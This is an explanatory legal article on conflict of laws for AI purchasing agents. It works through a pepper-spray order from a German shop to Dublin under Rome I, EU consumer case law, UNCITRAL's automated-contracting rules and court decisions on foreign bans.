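# Which jurisdiction's law an autonomous purchasing agent should follow

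## What is a purchasing agent, and why can several countries' laws apply to one purchase?

A purchasing agent is an AI system that selects goods, accepts terms and pays on a user's behalf, with little or no human approval of each step. The user is the person or firm the agent buys for, and the agent provider is the company that builds or runs the agent. Such agents reached ordinary consumers in 2026. Orders from abroad have involved more than one country's laws since the days of mail-order catalogues, but the buyer used to choose the shop. An agent can find the cheapest offer in a country the user never considered and complete the order there, even if the goods are legal where the shop is and a crime to own where the user lives.

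Many shopping assistants do less than this. *AI shopping agents*, a guide to the UK rules by the law firm CMS, distinguishes assisting systems, which search and recommend but leave the human to pay, from executing systems, which complete the transaction themselves. In its example, a user tells an executing system to buy a blue men's T-shirt in size XL, from any store, for between £30 and £40. "Any store" is harmless for a T-shirt, but for a knife or a medicine it leaves open which country's law applies, a question the user has probably not noticed.

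### Agent purchases in 2026

Banks and card networks ran the early European trials. Mastercard (2026) announced on 2 March that Banco Santander had carried out Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent, using Santander's real payment systems in a controlled environment. On 2 June, the payment processor Worldline, the bank ING and Mastercard announced another European first, a purchase in live production by an ING cardholder from a merchant in the Netherlands. According to The Paypers' *Worldline, ING and Mastercard execute first European agentic payment* (2026), the software in the demonstration was the merchant's own agent. It found concert tickets within a budget and waited for the customer's explicit approval, so it only loosely fits the term "purchasing agent". Visa (2026) reported on 2 July that agents had browsed, selected and started purchases at independent merchants,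 including lastminute.com and the retailer Frasers, on cards from over 30 European issuers. Visa's list of those issuers includes several German banks but none with its head office in Ireland.

Consumer products followed in the autumn. On 28 September Shopify, whose software runs online stores for other merchants, opened checkout in all of those stores to agents that work inside a shopper's browser. McSaveney's *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (2026) explained that agents could previously search a store and fill a cart. Now they can also change the delivery address and, once the shopper agrees, place the order. The change applied to merchants automatically, and Shopify's documentation describes no way to opt out. Meta brought its personal agent, Muse, to the UK in November, and Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced it for the EU on 7 December, with handmade Christmas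 gifts from Berlin among the advertised uses.

OpenAI's version is narrower. ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November, lets the company's "dots" agents pay by card, but only for US-based ChatGPT Pro subscribers who hold a US-issued card (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's head of product, credits mass-market agents such as Muse and dots with a "turning point" in this kind of commerce. He told Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, that a year earlier industry leaders had expected growth to come from communication protocols that take some technical skill to use. Mastercard sells payment services to this market, so Lambert has a commercial interest in promoting it, but the run of launches supports his claim.

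Most of these products still need a human at checkout. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Muse needs separate approval for each purchase, even when the shopper has connected the store and saved a payment method. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says there will be a security check every time. For now, "little or no human approval" describes the searching and form-filling better than the final step of buying. That may change, as OpenAI told Steele that it expects users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent", within limits on spending, category or period.

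The approval screen does little to solve the legal problem, even though a human makes the final decision. A ChatGPT Wallet user reviews the items, sees the total, picks a card and confirms with a face scan or fingerprint, but the screen doesn't show whether the goods are legal where the user lives. A user who doesn't know a product is banned will approve it like any other.

### One order, from instruction to delivery

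Suppose a buyer in Dublin asks an agent run by a US company to order pepper spray. The agent finds a can at a German web shop and pays with a card issued in Ireland. Even this small order involves at least four parties in three countries.

| Participant | Part in a purchase | In the Dublin order |
|---|---|---|
| User | Gives the instruction, holds the card, receives the goods | A resident of Dublin |
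| Agent provider | Builds or runs the purchasing agent | A US company |
| Merchant | Sells and dispatches the goods | A German web shop |
| Marketplace | Hosts the listings of many merchants and often takes the payment | None, because the shop sells from its own site |
| Issuer | The bank that issued the buyer's card | A bank in Ireland |
| Acquirer | The bank that accepts card payments for the merchant | Probably a bank in Germany |
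| Card network | Carries payment messages between the two banks and sets rules for both | Visa or Mastercard, both US companies |
| Carrier | Moves the parcel | A German parcel firm, then an Irish one |
| Customs | Controls goods entering and leaving a territory | The Irish customs service |

The order begins with an instruction, say "find me a pepper spray for under €20 and have it sent to my flat". Some payment systems turn this instruction into a purchase mandate, a signed, machine-readable record of what the user authorised the agent to buy and within what limits. The agent then compares products, picks a can, accepts the shop's terms and enters the Dublin address. At checkout the shop asks its acquirer for payment, and the acquirer sends the request to the issuer over the card network. The issuer checks whether the cardholder has authorised the payment, then approves or declines it.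 The shop packs the can and gives it to the carrier.

The parcel's route can matter too. It may travel by air, by ferry from the continent, or by lorry through Great Britain, where pepper spray is a prohibited weapon. If it goes through Great Britain, a third country's weapons law becomes relevant to the order. Germany and Ireland both belong to the EU's customs union, so goods already on the EU market need no customs declaration between them, but Irish officers can still seize a prohibited article they find in the post.

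### The same can in Germany and in Ireland

Germany's Weapons Act, the *Waffengesetz*, covers portable objects that by their nature remove or reduce a person's ability to attack or defend. A spray that the maker intends for use against animals, and labels accordingly, falls outside that definition, so German shops sell *Tierabwehrspray*, animal-defence spray, without a licence. Irritant sprays meant for use against people, by contrast, are prohibited weapons unless they carry an official test mark, which certifies that the irritant is approved as harmless to health and that the can has a limited range and spraying time.

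Irish law treats pepper spray as a firearm, like rifles and crossbows. The Law Reform Commission's *Firearms Act 1925* (1925), a consolidated text of the Act with its later amendments, defines a prohibited weapon as "any weapon of whatever description designed for the discharge of any noxious liquid", gas or other noxious thing. The same section lists prohibited weapons among firearms. Section 2, as the Commission's list of the Act's contents shows, restricts the possession, use and carriage of firearms, for which a person needs a firearm certificate. Section 17 also requires a licence to bring a firearm or prohibited weapon into the country.

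The Dublin buyer could apply for a certificate but would almost certainly be refused. In an answer of 18 February 2015, published by the Oireachtas (2015), the Irish parliament, the minister confirmed that the firearms restrictions apply to pepper spray. Under police guidelines revised in 2009, senior officers should not accept personal protection as a good reason for owning a firearm. The minister regarded personal protection as the only reason anyone would acquire pepper spray, so a certificate was "unlikely to be granted". The minister also had no plans to change the law.

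A buyer might argue that a can labelled as dog repellent falls outside the Irish definition, which begins with the word "weapon". The 2015 answer does not discuss animal sprays, and a minister's reading does not bind a court. Still, if self-defence is the only reason to own pepper spray, the label is unlikely to persuade an Irish judge. The German shop can truthfully advertise the can as licence-free in Germany. An agent that reads only the product page will therefore ship the can to Dublin without checking Irish law.

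### Three legal questions and a set of private rules

Asking which law applies to this order raises more than one question. Suppose first that the can arrives empty and the shop refuses a refund. The buyer needs to know which country's courts may hear the complaint, which lawyers call jurisdiction. The court that takes the case must then decide which country's contract law applies. This is called the governing law, and it decides the rights and duties under the contract, such as whether the buyer gets a replacement or the money back. The two answers can differ, so an Irish court may well apply German contract law.

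The rules for answering both questions are called conflict of laws, or private international law. They use connecting factors, which are facts such as residence or place of delivery that tie a matter to one country's law. For consumer sales in the EU, the answers depend largely on directed activity, which is conduct showing that a trader intended to sell to consumers in a given country, such as advertising there.

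Separate rules, called regulatory bans, determine whether anyone in Dublin may have the can at all. These are public-law or criminal-law prohibitions on selling, exporting, importing, possessing or paying for goods, and they apply whatever the contract says. Each state decides how far its own bans reach. One state may prohibit possession on its territory, another may prohibit its own citizens from dealing in certain goods anywhere in the world, and several bans can apply to one parcel at the same time.

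The first two questions do not settle whether the buyer may legally possess the can. Suppose the contract validly chooses German law and the German courts. The sale is then valid under German law, but the buyer in Dublin still has an uncertified firearm. Suppose instead that an Irish tourist buys the can in Munich for use there, under a contract that names Irish law. Irish contract law would decide about refunds, but the choice would not make it a crime to hold the can in Bavaria, because the Irish restriction applies to possession in Ireland. A contract allocates rights between buyer and seller. Police, prosecutors and customs officers are not parties to it, and a criminal court applies the criminal law of its own state whatever the buyer and seller agreed.

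The separation is not complete, because a ban can affect the contract in two ways. A court may refuse to enforce a contract for illegal goods. Some rules are also so important to a state that its courts apply them whatever law governs the contract. Lawyers call these overriding mandatory provisions. The choice of court or governing law, however, hardly ever lifts the ban.

Besides the laws, companies impose private rules through their contracts and software. Card networks set rules for issuers and acquirers, and acquirers pass many of them on to merchants. Carriers publish lists of items they will not carry. Shops decide whether to allow agents at all: Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026) lists Amazon among those that have blocked them, and Steele adds that United Airlines has announced restrictions on both direct access and access through travel agencies.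 The usual penalty for breaking a private rule is a declined payment, a contractual charge or a closed account, and the breach is not in itself a crime. In practice, though, these rules often stop a purchase before any law does. For example, a buyer in Dublin could not order anything through ChatGPT Wallet today, because the card is Irish.

### Who has to obey

None of these laws binds the purchasing agent itself. An AI system is not a legal person in Ireland, Germany or the United States, so it cannot own the can, owe the price, hold a firearm certificate or stand trial. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, but no such status followed. The word "agent" is also slightly misleading, because in agency law it means a person who acts for another person, the principal.

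US legislation on electronic contracts rests on the same assumption. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law in force in 49 of the 50 states, defines an electronic agent as "a computer program or an electronic or other automated means" used to act without review by a person. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, an analysis by the US think tank Future of Privacy Forum, concludes that such a program can probably bind its user to a contract, which would make the user the buyer.

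So asking what law an agent should follow means asking how a firm should build it so that the people and companies involved in a purchase meet their own legal duties. Those duties differ by party. The Dublin user must not possess the spray without a certificate, and the issuer has its own obligations as a bank. CMS describes a similar split in UK consumer law, where the retailer, as the contracting trader, must give the buyer certain information before an order, while the agent provider may be separately liable for a design that misleads people.

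A cautious provider might adopt the strictest-law rule, under which the agent buys only if every country with any link to the purchase permits the goods. This rule is simple to state and would certainly stop the Dublin order. It would also stop an Irishwoman who lives in Munich from buying a can from a nearby shop with her old Dublin bank card, although that purchase is legal. Declining a lawful purchase like hers is an over-refusal. The main alternative is the step-by-step rule, under which the agent divides the purchase into steps and applies to each step only the laws whose terms cover it. For the woman in Munich, the agent would have to find out whether any Irish law forbids the card payment, since the can itself never leaves Germany.

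## Which country's law governs the contract the agent makes?

A court can look for a contract's governing law only if there is a contract, and there is some doubt about whether an order placed by software creates one. The user in Dublin may never have read the German shop's terms, and perhaps nobody at the shop read the order before a worker packed it. Under section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. A program and a human can also form one. Section 14 leaves the contract's terms to the applicable substantive law, so a court still needs conflict-of-laws rules to decide which country's law applies to a cross-border order.

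UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, published a similar text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, for legislators in any country. Under its Article 5, a court may not treat a contract as invalid solely because no human reviewed or intervened in the steps that formed it, though the contract can still be invalid on other grounds.

### Whose contract, and whose knowledge

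Article 7 of the Model Law sets out how to decide whose contract it is. The parties may agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, for instance through the rules of a platform they both use. Without such an agreement, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law lists facts that help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the Dublin order, the agent provider controls much of the system, but the user started the task and wants the can, so the user is most likely the buyer. That remains true if the agent does something unexpected, although the user keeps any claim against the provider for faulty design.

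Article 8, which is optional, softens this result. Suppose the agent orders 500 cans for a one-bedroom flat. The shop cannot rely on the order if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the shop should have realised that.

The Model Law binds nobody until a state enacts it, and it gives way to consumer-protection law. European law takes a similar approach without it. In a 2012 case about an online flight booking, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided that the person who uses a computer system to communicate, not the system, makes the declaration. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars, has drafted principles for digital assistants that shop for consumers. HCCH's *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2024) reports that these principles set conditions for attributing an assistant's actions to its user and keep all consumer legislation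 applicable to the resulting contract.

Deciding what the user "knew" is harder, and it matters when one side wants to escape a contract because of a mistake. The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software. In April 2017 a fault at the exchange left the order book almost empty. B2C2's software then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate, because its programmer had set an extreme fallback price for when market data ran short. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

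Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake, because the traders on the other side had not meant to pay such prices. The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he had known that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit that. It found neither, so it upheld the contracts. Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the mistake obvious.

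The majority relied on the software being deterministic, meaning that it did only what it was programmed to do. A purchasing agent built on a language model does not work that way. If the German shop mistakenly lists a €20 can at 20 cents, the engineers who built the agent have never thought about pepper-spray prices, and the user may not see the listing until the can arrives. Under the majority's test, perhaps nobody on the buyer's side would count as knowing of the error, and a shop could almost never cancel. Mance's test would be more workable here. UNCITRAL's working group considered a general rule on state of mind, but the Commission left the matter to judges.

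### The steps of Rome I

Irish and German courts use the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), known as Rome I, to decide which country's law governs a contract. It applies in every EU country except Denmark, and it can select the law of any country, including the United States. Article 1 limits it to civil and commercial obligations and excludes customs and administrative matters, so Rome I does not determine whether the can may enter Ireland.

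Article 3 lets the parties choose the law. They usually do so in the shop's standard terms, which the agent accepts. Even outside consumer sales, if everything else about a deal is located in one country, the rules of that country that parties cannot contract out of still apply when they choose a foreign law.

If the parties chose no law, Article 4 determines which law applies. A sale of goods falls under the law of the country where the seller has its habitual residence. For a company, this is the location of its central administration, or of the branch that made the contract or has to perform it. A court may apply another country's law if the contract is "manifestly more closely connected" with that country. Two firms whose agents trade with each other will normally need only Articles 3 and 4.

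Article 6 changes the result for consumers, meaning people who buy for purposes outside their trade or profession. If the seller does business in the consumer's home country, or directs its activities there, and the contract falls within those activities, that country's law governs. The parties may still choose another law, but the consumer keeps every protection under home-country law that a contract cannot remove. These include ordinary consumer rights, so they are a much wider group than the overriding mandatory provisions. If the seller neither does business in the consumer's country nor directs its activities there, the court applies Articles 3 and 4, which usually lead to the seller's law.

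A user may also object that they never agreed to the shop's terms. The law that would govern the contract normally decides this too. But Article 10(2) lets the user rely on the law of their own country to show that they did not consent, if it would be unreasonable to judge their conduct by the foreign law. A user whose agent accepted terms in an unfamiliar language has a plausible argument. The argument is weaker if the user told the agent to buy from any shop and accept whatever terms it found.

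### When does a shop direct its activity to the user's country?

The main answer comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in the joined cases *Pammer* and *Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), available free on BAILII. Mr Pammer, who lived in Austria, booked a freighter voyage with a German shipping company after seeing it on an intermediary's website. Mr Heller, who lived in Germany, booked rooms at an Austrian hotel online. Both cases concerned which court had jurisdiction, but the recitals to Rome I call for "directed activity" to be interpreted the same way for jurisdiction and applicable law.

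The CJEU held that, before the contract, the trader must have shown an intention to do business with consumers in other countries, including the user's. It is not enough that consumers there can open the site, and it makes no difference whether they can order on it or only find an address. The judgment sorts the possible evidence roughly as follows.

| Weight | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Clear sign | The site names the user's country as one it serves; the trader pays a search engine to reach consumers there |
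| May count, often in combination | A phone number with an international code; a domain such as .com or .eu, or one from another country; travel directions from abroad; reviews by foreign customers; a choice of other languages or currencies |
| Does not count | An email or street address; a phone number without an international code; the usual language and currency of the trader's own country |

A purchasing agent can read most of this evidence from the shop's site, though it cannot see what the shop spent on advertising. The user may see none of it. If the agent translates a German page, the user reads English, but that doesn't show that the shop offered English. The currency doesn't help distinguish Germany from Ireland, since both use the euro. A menu of delivery countries that includes Ireland would be far more useful, because it names the country.

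An intermediary's website can also count against the trader. According to BAILII's text of the judgment, this depends on how the two were linked and whether the trader knew or should have known of the intermediary's international business. A purchasing agent works for the buyer, so its activity in Ireland should not normally count as the shop's. That could change if the shop supplies its catalogue to an agent provider for display to Irish users, or pays for a better position in the results those users see. Shopify's decision to open its merchants' checkouts to agents is weaker evidence against the merchants, because it applied to them automatically.

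### Must the advertising have caused the sale?

If the agent finds the shop, the user may never have seen any advertising. *Emrek* (2013) suggests that this need not matter. Mr Emrek, who lived in Germany, bought a used car from Mr Sabranovic, a dealer just across the French border, and then sued in Germany over the warranty. According to a University of Aberdeen case summary, the German court saw signs that the dealer directed his activity at Germany, in particular the French and German phone numbers on his site. But Emrek had never seen the site before he bought the car.

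Courts in German-speaking countries had required the consumer to show that the trader's activity led to the contract, but the CJEU rejected that condition. According to the blog Conflict of Laws, its two main reasons were that the text does not expressly require a causal link and that the provision exists to protect consumers. The court's press release, *La Cour précise la portée de la protection des consommateurs* (2013), confirms that the consumer can sue at home even if the advertising did not lead to the contract. A causal link still helps as evidence that the trader directed its activity to the consumer's country.

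So an Irish user should keep home-country protection when a shop directs its business at Ireland but the agent finds it by another route. A shop's lawyer could object that *Emrek* interpreted the rules on jurisdiction rather than governing law, and that recital 25 of Rome I describes contracts concluded "as a result of" the directed activity. But Article 6 requires only that the contract fall within the scope of that activity, and a recital cannot add a condition to an article. A court would therefore probably follow *Emrek* on governing law too.

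### What if the terms name only the seller's law?

Many shops that sell across borders write their own country's law into their standard terms. For example, the Amazon terms that the CJEU examined in *VKI v Amazon* in 2016 provided for Luxembourg law. The CJEU's *Electronic Commerce and Contractual Obligations* (2020) recounts that Amazon EU, a company established in Luxembourg, sold goods online to consumers in several member states, and that an Austrian consumer association challenged its terms.

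The court allowed such a choice in principle. But according to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis' summary, *ECJ rules on fairness of standard choice of law clauses*, the clause is unfair if it does not tell consumers that they also keep the mandatory protection of their home country's law. An unfair clause does not bind the consumer, and without a valid choice, Article 6 applies the law of the consumer's home country.

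An agent that reads "German law applies" should therefore find out whether the shop targeted customers in Ireland before telling the Dublin user that Irish consumer rights don't apply.

### A shop that never aimed at Ireland

Now suppose the agent finds the cheapest can at a small hunting shop in Bavaria. The site is in German and has a .de address, a local phone number and no list of foreign countries. The address form happens to accept any text, so the agent enters the Dublin address, and the shop posts the parcel.

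A court would find very little evidence from before the contract that the shop had meant to sell to Irish consumers, and one order from Dublin does not show that it had. Under Article 6(3), the court would then apply Articles 3 and 4, and German law would govern the sale whether or not the shop's terms named it. The EU's Geo-blocking Regulation, which restricts discrimination against customers from other member states, does not change this, because a shop does not direct its activity abroad merely by complying with it.

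The user could argue that this is unfair, but the shop has the better argument. In the user's favour, people who shopped abroad used to know they were doing so, whereas an agent can buy from a foreign shop without the user noticing. Under Rome I's recitals, weaker parties deserve more favourable rules, and in *Pammer* the CJEU noted that the internet had made consumers more vulnerable. But the EU's legislators replaced the old conditions about the consumer's conduct with conditions about the trader's alone, and they rejected a proposal to treat every accessible online offer as directed activity. Neither the user nor the Bavarian shop chose to deal across a border, and the shop had no reason to study Irish law.

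Within the EU, the loss of protection is usually modest because directives have brought consumer law closer together. Ireland and Germany both give a buyer 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. But a buyer in Ireland generally has six years to sue over faulty goods, compared with two in Germany, and Irish law also lets a consumer reject faulty goods outright within 30 days. If the shop is in the United States, the user could lose much more, since US law has no general right to cancel an online purchase. An agent that compares only prices would miss this difference. An agent could at least warn the user when a site shows no sign of serving the user's country, or prefer a slightly more expensive shop that does.

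### Could agency law supply a better rule?

Article 1(2)(g) of Rome I excludes the question of whether an agent can bind a principal to a third party. Most EU countries apply their own rules to it, but France, the Netherlands and Portugal apply the Hague Agency Convention of 1978. The convention's only other party is Argentina, so neither an Irish nor a German court would apply it to the Dublin order.

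The convention's rules would not fit the software well in any case, because they cover only agents who are persons. The convention generally applies the law of the country where the agent has its business establishment. In some situations, including when the agent has no establishment, it applies the law of the country where the agent acted. A program has no establishment, so a court would have to decide where it "acted", and might choose the location of a server.

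A court could instead treat the agent provider as the user's legal agent. The law of a US state might then decide whether a Dublin user owes money to a German shop, which neither of them would expect. It seems better to treat the program as the user's tool, as UNCITRAL does, and the order as the user's own declaration. Agency law would still matter if a person or firm uses software to buy on someone else's behalf, and the Model Law leaves it in place for such cases.

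### Why not use the server's location?

The location of the computers that run the agent is a poor connecting factor because it has little to do with the sale. A provider can move a task between data centres in different countries while the agent is comparing prices. Neither the user nor the shop can normally see where the agent runs, and a provider could pick a country simply because its law was convenient.

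Lawmakers have mostly avoided using server location to decide which country's law governs a contract. The European Union based Rome I on the parties' habitual residence when the contract is made, so that they could foresee which law would apply. The UN's 2005 convention on electronic contracts likewise provides that a location is not a place of business merely because a party's computer equipment is there. Server location may matter under other laws, such as those on data protection, but it should not determine who pays for faulty goods.

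### The United States and the UN sales convention

US courts have no directed-activity test for governing law. Many follow the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, an influential 1971 summary of the rules. Under section 187, a court normally respects the parties' choice of law. It can refuse if the chosen state has no substantial relationship to the deal and there is no other reasonable basis for the choice. It can also refuse if the choice would violate a fundamental policy of a state that has a materially greater interest and whose law would otherwise have governed. A consumer may keep home-state protection under this second exception, but has to argue for it case by case.

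If the parties did not choose a governing law, courts following section 188 apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. They weigh the places of contracting, negotiation and performance, the location of the goods, and where the parties live or do business. The places of contracting and negotiation mean little when a purchasing agent makes the contract, so the parties' locations and the place of delivery should count for more.

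For sales of goods in the US, section 1-301 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly all states have enacted, lets the parties choose the law of a state or country with a "reasonable relation" to the transaction. If they don't choose, a court applies its own state's version of the Code if the transaction has an "appropriate relation" to that state. If the user lived in Boston instead of Dublin, a Massachusetts court would probably accept a German shop's choice of German law, and would probably apply Massachusetts law if the shop's terms didn't specify a law.

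The UN sales convention of 1980 supplies a single set of rules for international sales, and both Germany and the United States belong to it, but it does not cover most consumer purchases. Article 2 excludes goods bought for personal, family or household use, because the drafters did not want to interfere with national consumer law. The exclusion does not apply if the seller neither knew nor ought to have known that the goods were for such use. An agent that orders in bulk and gives no sign of a private buyer could therefore bring a consumer's purchase under the convention by accident, though an order for a single can sent to a flat should not have this effect.

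### Which court hears the case?

In the EU, a separate regulation, Brussels I, determines where each side can sue. If the shop directed its activity to Ireland, the buyer can sue in Ireland or Germany, while the shop can normally sue the buyer only in Ireland. A clause in the shop's terms cannot remove these protections if it was agreed before the dispute arose.

If the shop never targeted customers in Ireland, the buyer can sue in Germany. The buyer may also be able to sue in Ireland, because a court at the place of delivery can hear disputes over a sale of goods. Suing in Ireland depends on the contract, which may name another place of delivery or a German court.

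### What remains unsettled

The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), a 93-member organisation that drafts treaties on conflict of laws, has begun to list the unresolved questions. Its January report, *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2026), identifies three raised by the UNCITRAL Model Law: how to locate the parties, which connecting factors to use when a contract does not specify a governing law or court, and whether traditional ideas of contract formation and performance still fit automated deals. The report also leaves open how existing rules apply to disputes about AI, what to do where countries regulate automated contracting differently, and how far mandatory consumer law should limit the parties' choice.

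These gaps are smaller than they sound when an agent buys a physical item like a can of spray, because the sale has an identifiable seller and a delivery address. They matter more when two agents trade something digital and neither discloses whom it represents.

No new rule has followed so far. At their meeting of 3 to 6 March, the members told the secretariat to keep monitoring automated contracting (HCCH, *Conclusions & Decisions*, 2026). The secretariat will report in 2027, and members will decide only after that whether to go further. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that firms could put into their own contracts. The draft, dated 28 May, is not yet an official position of the European Law Institute, and it would not cover the Dublin user because it applies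 only to contracts between businesses.

### The pepper-spray order under these rules

For the Dublin buyer, the result depends mostly on whether the German shop aimed at Ireland.

| Did the shop aim at Ireland? | Law named in the terms | Law governing the sale | Irish consumer protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | Irish | Applies in full |
| Yes | German | German | Mandatory rights remain |
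| No | None | German | Normally lost |
| No | German | German | Normally lost |

The table covers only the sale. The user also has a contract with the US agent provider, whose terms might specify California law. If the provider offers its agent to consumers in Ireland, Article 6 also applies to that contract, and the user keeps the mandatory Irish protections against the provider. This could matter most to the user whose agent bought from the Bavarian shop. That user may have little ground for complaint against a seller that sent exactly what the agent ordered, but could still complain that the provider's agent bought a prohibited weapon without a warning.

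## Can a choice-of-law clause avoid a ban?

A clause choosing German law doesn't lift the Irish ban on the can, and it may not settle what the Dublin user and the German shop owe each other. If the shop sues for the price or the user sues for a refund, the court may let the Irish ban affect the contract despite the clause.

### Rules that override the chosen law

Article 9(1) of Rome I defines an overriding mandatory provision as one that a country regards as crucial for safeguarding its public interests, "such as its political, social or economic organisation". Such a rule applies to every situation within its scope, whatever law governs the contract. Under Recital 37, courts should read the category narrowly. The 14-day right to cancel an online order normally does not qualify, but a restriction on firearms almost certainly does. According to the encyclopedia entry *Overriding Mandatory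 Provisions* (Max-EuP 2012), such rules pursue public goals rather than balancing the interests of two contracting parties. That is why states don't let the parties avoid them by choosing another law.

Article 9(2) lets a court apply the overriding provisions of its own country's law. An Irish judge could therefore apply the Firearms Act even if German law governed the rest of the sale. The case must have a real link to the court's country, at least under Rome II, the corresponding regulation for claims outside contract. EAPIL's *CJEU Adds Requirements for Application of Overriding Mandatory Provisions* (2024) describes a dispute in which German law applied because the damage occurred in Germany, but the Bulgarian court wanted to apply a Bulgarian statute. The CJEU told it to check first that the case was sufficiently connected to Bulgaria. A parcel addressed to a Dublin resident would easily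 pass a similar test in Ireland.

In a German court, the Irish ban is foreign law, so the judge has less freedom to apply it. Article 9(3) allows a court to give effect to the overriding provisions of the country where the contract's obligations "have to be or have been performed", but only if those provisions make performance unlawful. Even then, the court can decide not to apply them, and it must consider their nature and purpose and the consequences of applying them or not.

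The shop could argue that it performs in Germany by handing the parcel to the carrier. The user would reply that the shop promised delivery to Dublin. In *Car Trim*, a 2010 case about jurisdiction, the CJEU held that a seller delivers goods where the buyer physically receives them, unless the contract provides otherwise. That ruling supports the user, though it doesn't settle the meaning of Article 9(3).

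The article is narrow because of a political compromise. Under Rome I's predecessor, a 1980 convention, courts could apply the overriding rules of any country closely connected to the case, although Germany and some other states opted out. Lehmann and Ungerer (2018) recount in *Applying or Taking Account of Foreign Overriding Mandatory Provisions* that the British government threatened to stay out of Rome I unless the negotiators restricted the application of foreign rules, because it feared uncertainty over financial contracts under English law. Lehmann and Ungerer think the restriction went too far. A state that bans the sale of weapons or of its cultural treasures may have good reason to expect respect for the ban, even when the parties perform the contract elsewhere.

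### Foreign bans as facts

In *Nikiforidis*, the CJEU (2016) had to decide whether a court could go beyond Article 9(3). Mr Nikiforidis taught at a Greek state school in Nuremberg under a contract governed by German law. During the debt crisis, Greece passed two laws cutting public salaries, by 12% and then a further 3%, and the school reduced his pay. He sued in Germany for the difference. Greece was neither the forum nor the place where he worked, so its laws did not fit Article 9(2) or 9(3).

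The CJEU held that the list in Article 9 is complete, so a court may not apply the overriding provisions of any other country as legal rules, even though EU states have a duty to cooperate with each other. But the court may take such provisions into account "as a matter of fact" if the law governing the contract allows it. *Pay Day* (von Hein, 2017) reports that the German Federal Labour Court then found no rule in German labour law that allowed this, because an employer's financial difficulties do not oblige an employee to accept a permanent pay cut. The labour court also decided that the teacher's contract was too old for Rome I to apply.

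Taking a law into account is hard to distinguish from applying it. Lehmann and Ungerer quote Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the CJEU in the case and called the practical difference "almost imperceptible". They would have courts take a foreign ban into account only if a state actually enforces it and it physically stops someone from performing the contract.

German courts have taken some foreign bans into account by treating contracts that violate them as immoral, and therefore void under section 138 of the Civil Code. In 1927 the highest court refused to uphold a sale of cocaine for shipment to India, which prohibited the import to protect public health. In 1972 its successor rejected an insurance claim for Nigerian masks lost on the way to Germany, because nobody had obtained the permission that Nigeria required for exporting cultural goods. But the same court upheld contracts to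 smuggle people out of East Germany, since East Germany's ban on leaving violated the right to leave one's own country.

German courts have also treated a foreign ban as making performance impossible. In 1918, for example, a German court accepted that Britain's wartime ban on trading with the enemy made it impossible for an English company to perform its contract with a German creditor. Under later case law, German courts take account of foreign rules that serve a state's economic or governmental purposes only so far as that state can enforce them on its own territory.

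The pepper-spray order is better treated as a case of impossibility than of immorality. The judges in the cocaine case relied on a prohibition they considered common to all "cultured countries", but German shops sell animal spray openly. Irish customs officers can, however, prevent delivery by seizing the parcel in Ireland.

### The public-policy exception

Article 21 of Rome I lets a court refuse to apply a provision of the governing law, but only if the result would be "manifestly incompatible" with the public policy of the forum. Article 9, by contrast, lets a court apply a rule from outside the governing law. If German law obliged the user to accept the can and pay for it, an Irish judge could use Article 21 to refuse to order this, but would probably not need to, because the Firearms Act already applies through Article 9(2). A German judge could not use Article 21 merely because the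 sale offended Irish policy.

### The English cases

English courts developed their own rules on foreign bans long before Rome I, and Irish judges often find English decisions persuasive. In the Court of Appeal's *Ralli Brothers v. Compania Naviera Sota y Aznar* (1920), an English firm had chartered a Spanish ship to carry jute from Calcutta to Barcelona for £50 a ton. The firm paid half in London when the ship sailed, and the cargo's receivers were to pay the rest in Barcelona. But by the time the second payment was due, a Spanish decree had capped the freight at 875 pesetas a ton, well below the agreed price. The receivers offered the legal maximum, and the shipowners sued the English firm for the remainder.

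English law governed the contract and did not cap the price. The shipowners still lost because the payment was due in Spain, where the law prohibited it. The court struck out only the excess over 875 pesetas, and its ruling did not require anyone to have intended a breach. This decision became the model for Article 9(3).

In *Foster v Driscoll* (1929), a group in Britain planned to sell 7,500 cases of whisky for smuggling into the United States during Prohibition, then fell out and sued each other. They were to load the whisky in London and make all payments in Europe, so the agreement didn't require them to do anything in the United States. The Court of Appeal still refused to enforce it, because its purpose was to break the law of a friendly country.

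The House of Lords confirmed this approach in *Regazzoni v. K. C. Sethia (1944) Ltd* (1957). Sethia, an English company, had agreed to sell Indian jute bags to Regazzoni, who lived in Switzerland and planned to send them on from Genoa to South Africa. India prohibited direct and indirect exports to South Africa, and Quimbee's *Regazzoni v. K. C. Sethia (1944) Ltd* notes that both sides knew of the ban. Sethia backed out and Regazzoni sued, but he lost, even though Sethia had joined in the plan. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Denning had said that people who "knowingly agree together to break the laws of a friendly country" could not ask an English court to help them. According to *Enforcement of Contracts Involving Corruption or Illegality* (1997), it was enough that one party intended the breach and the other knew.

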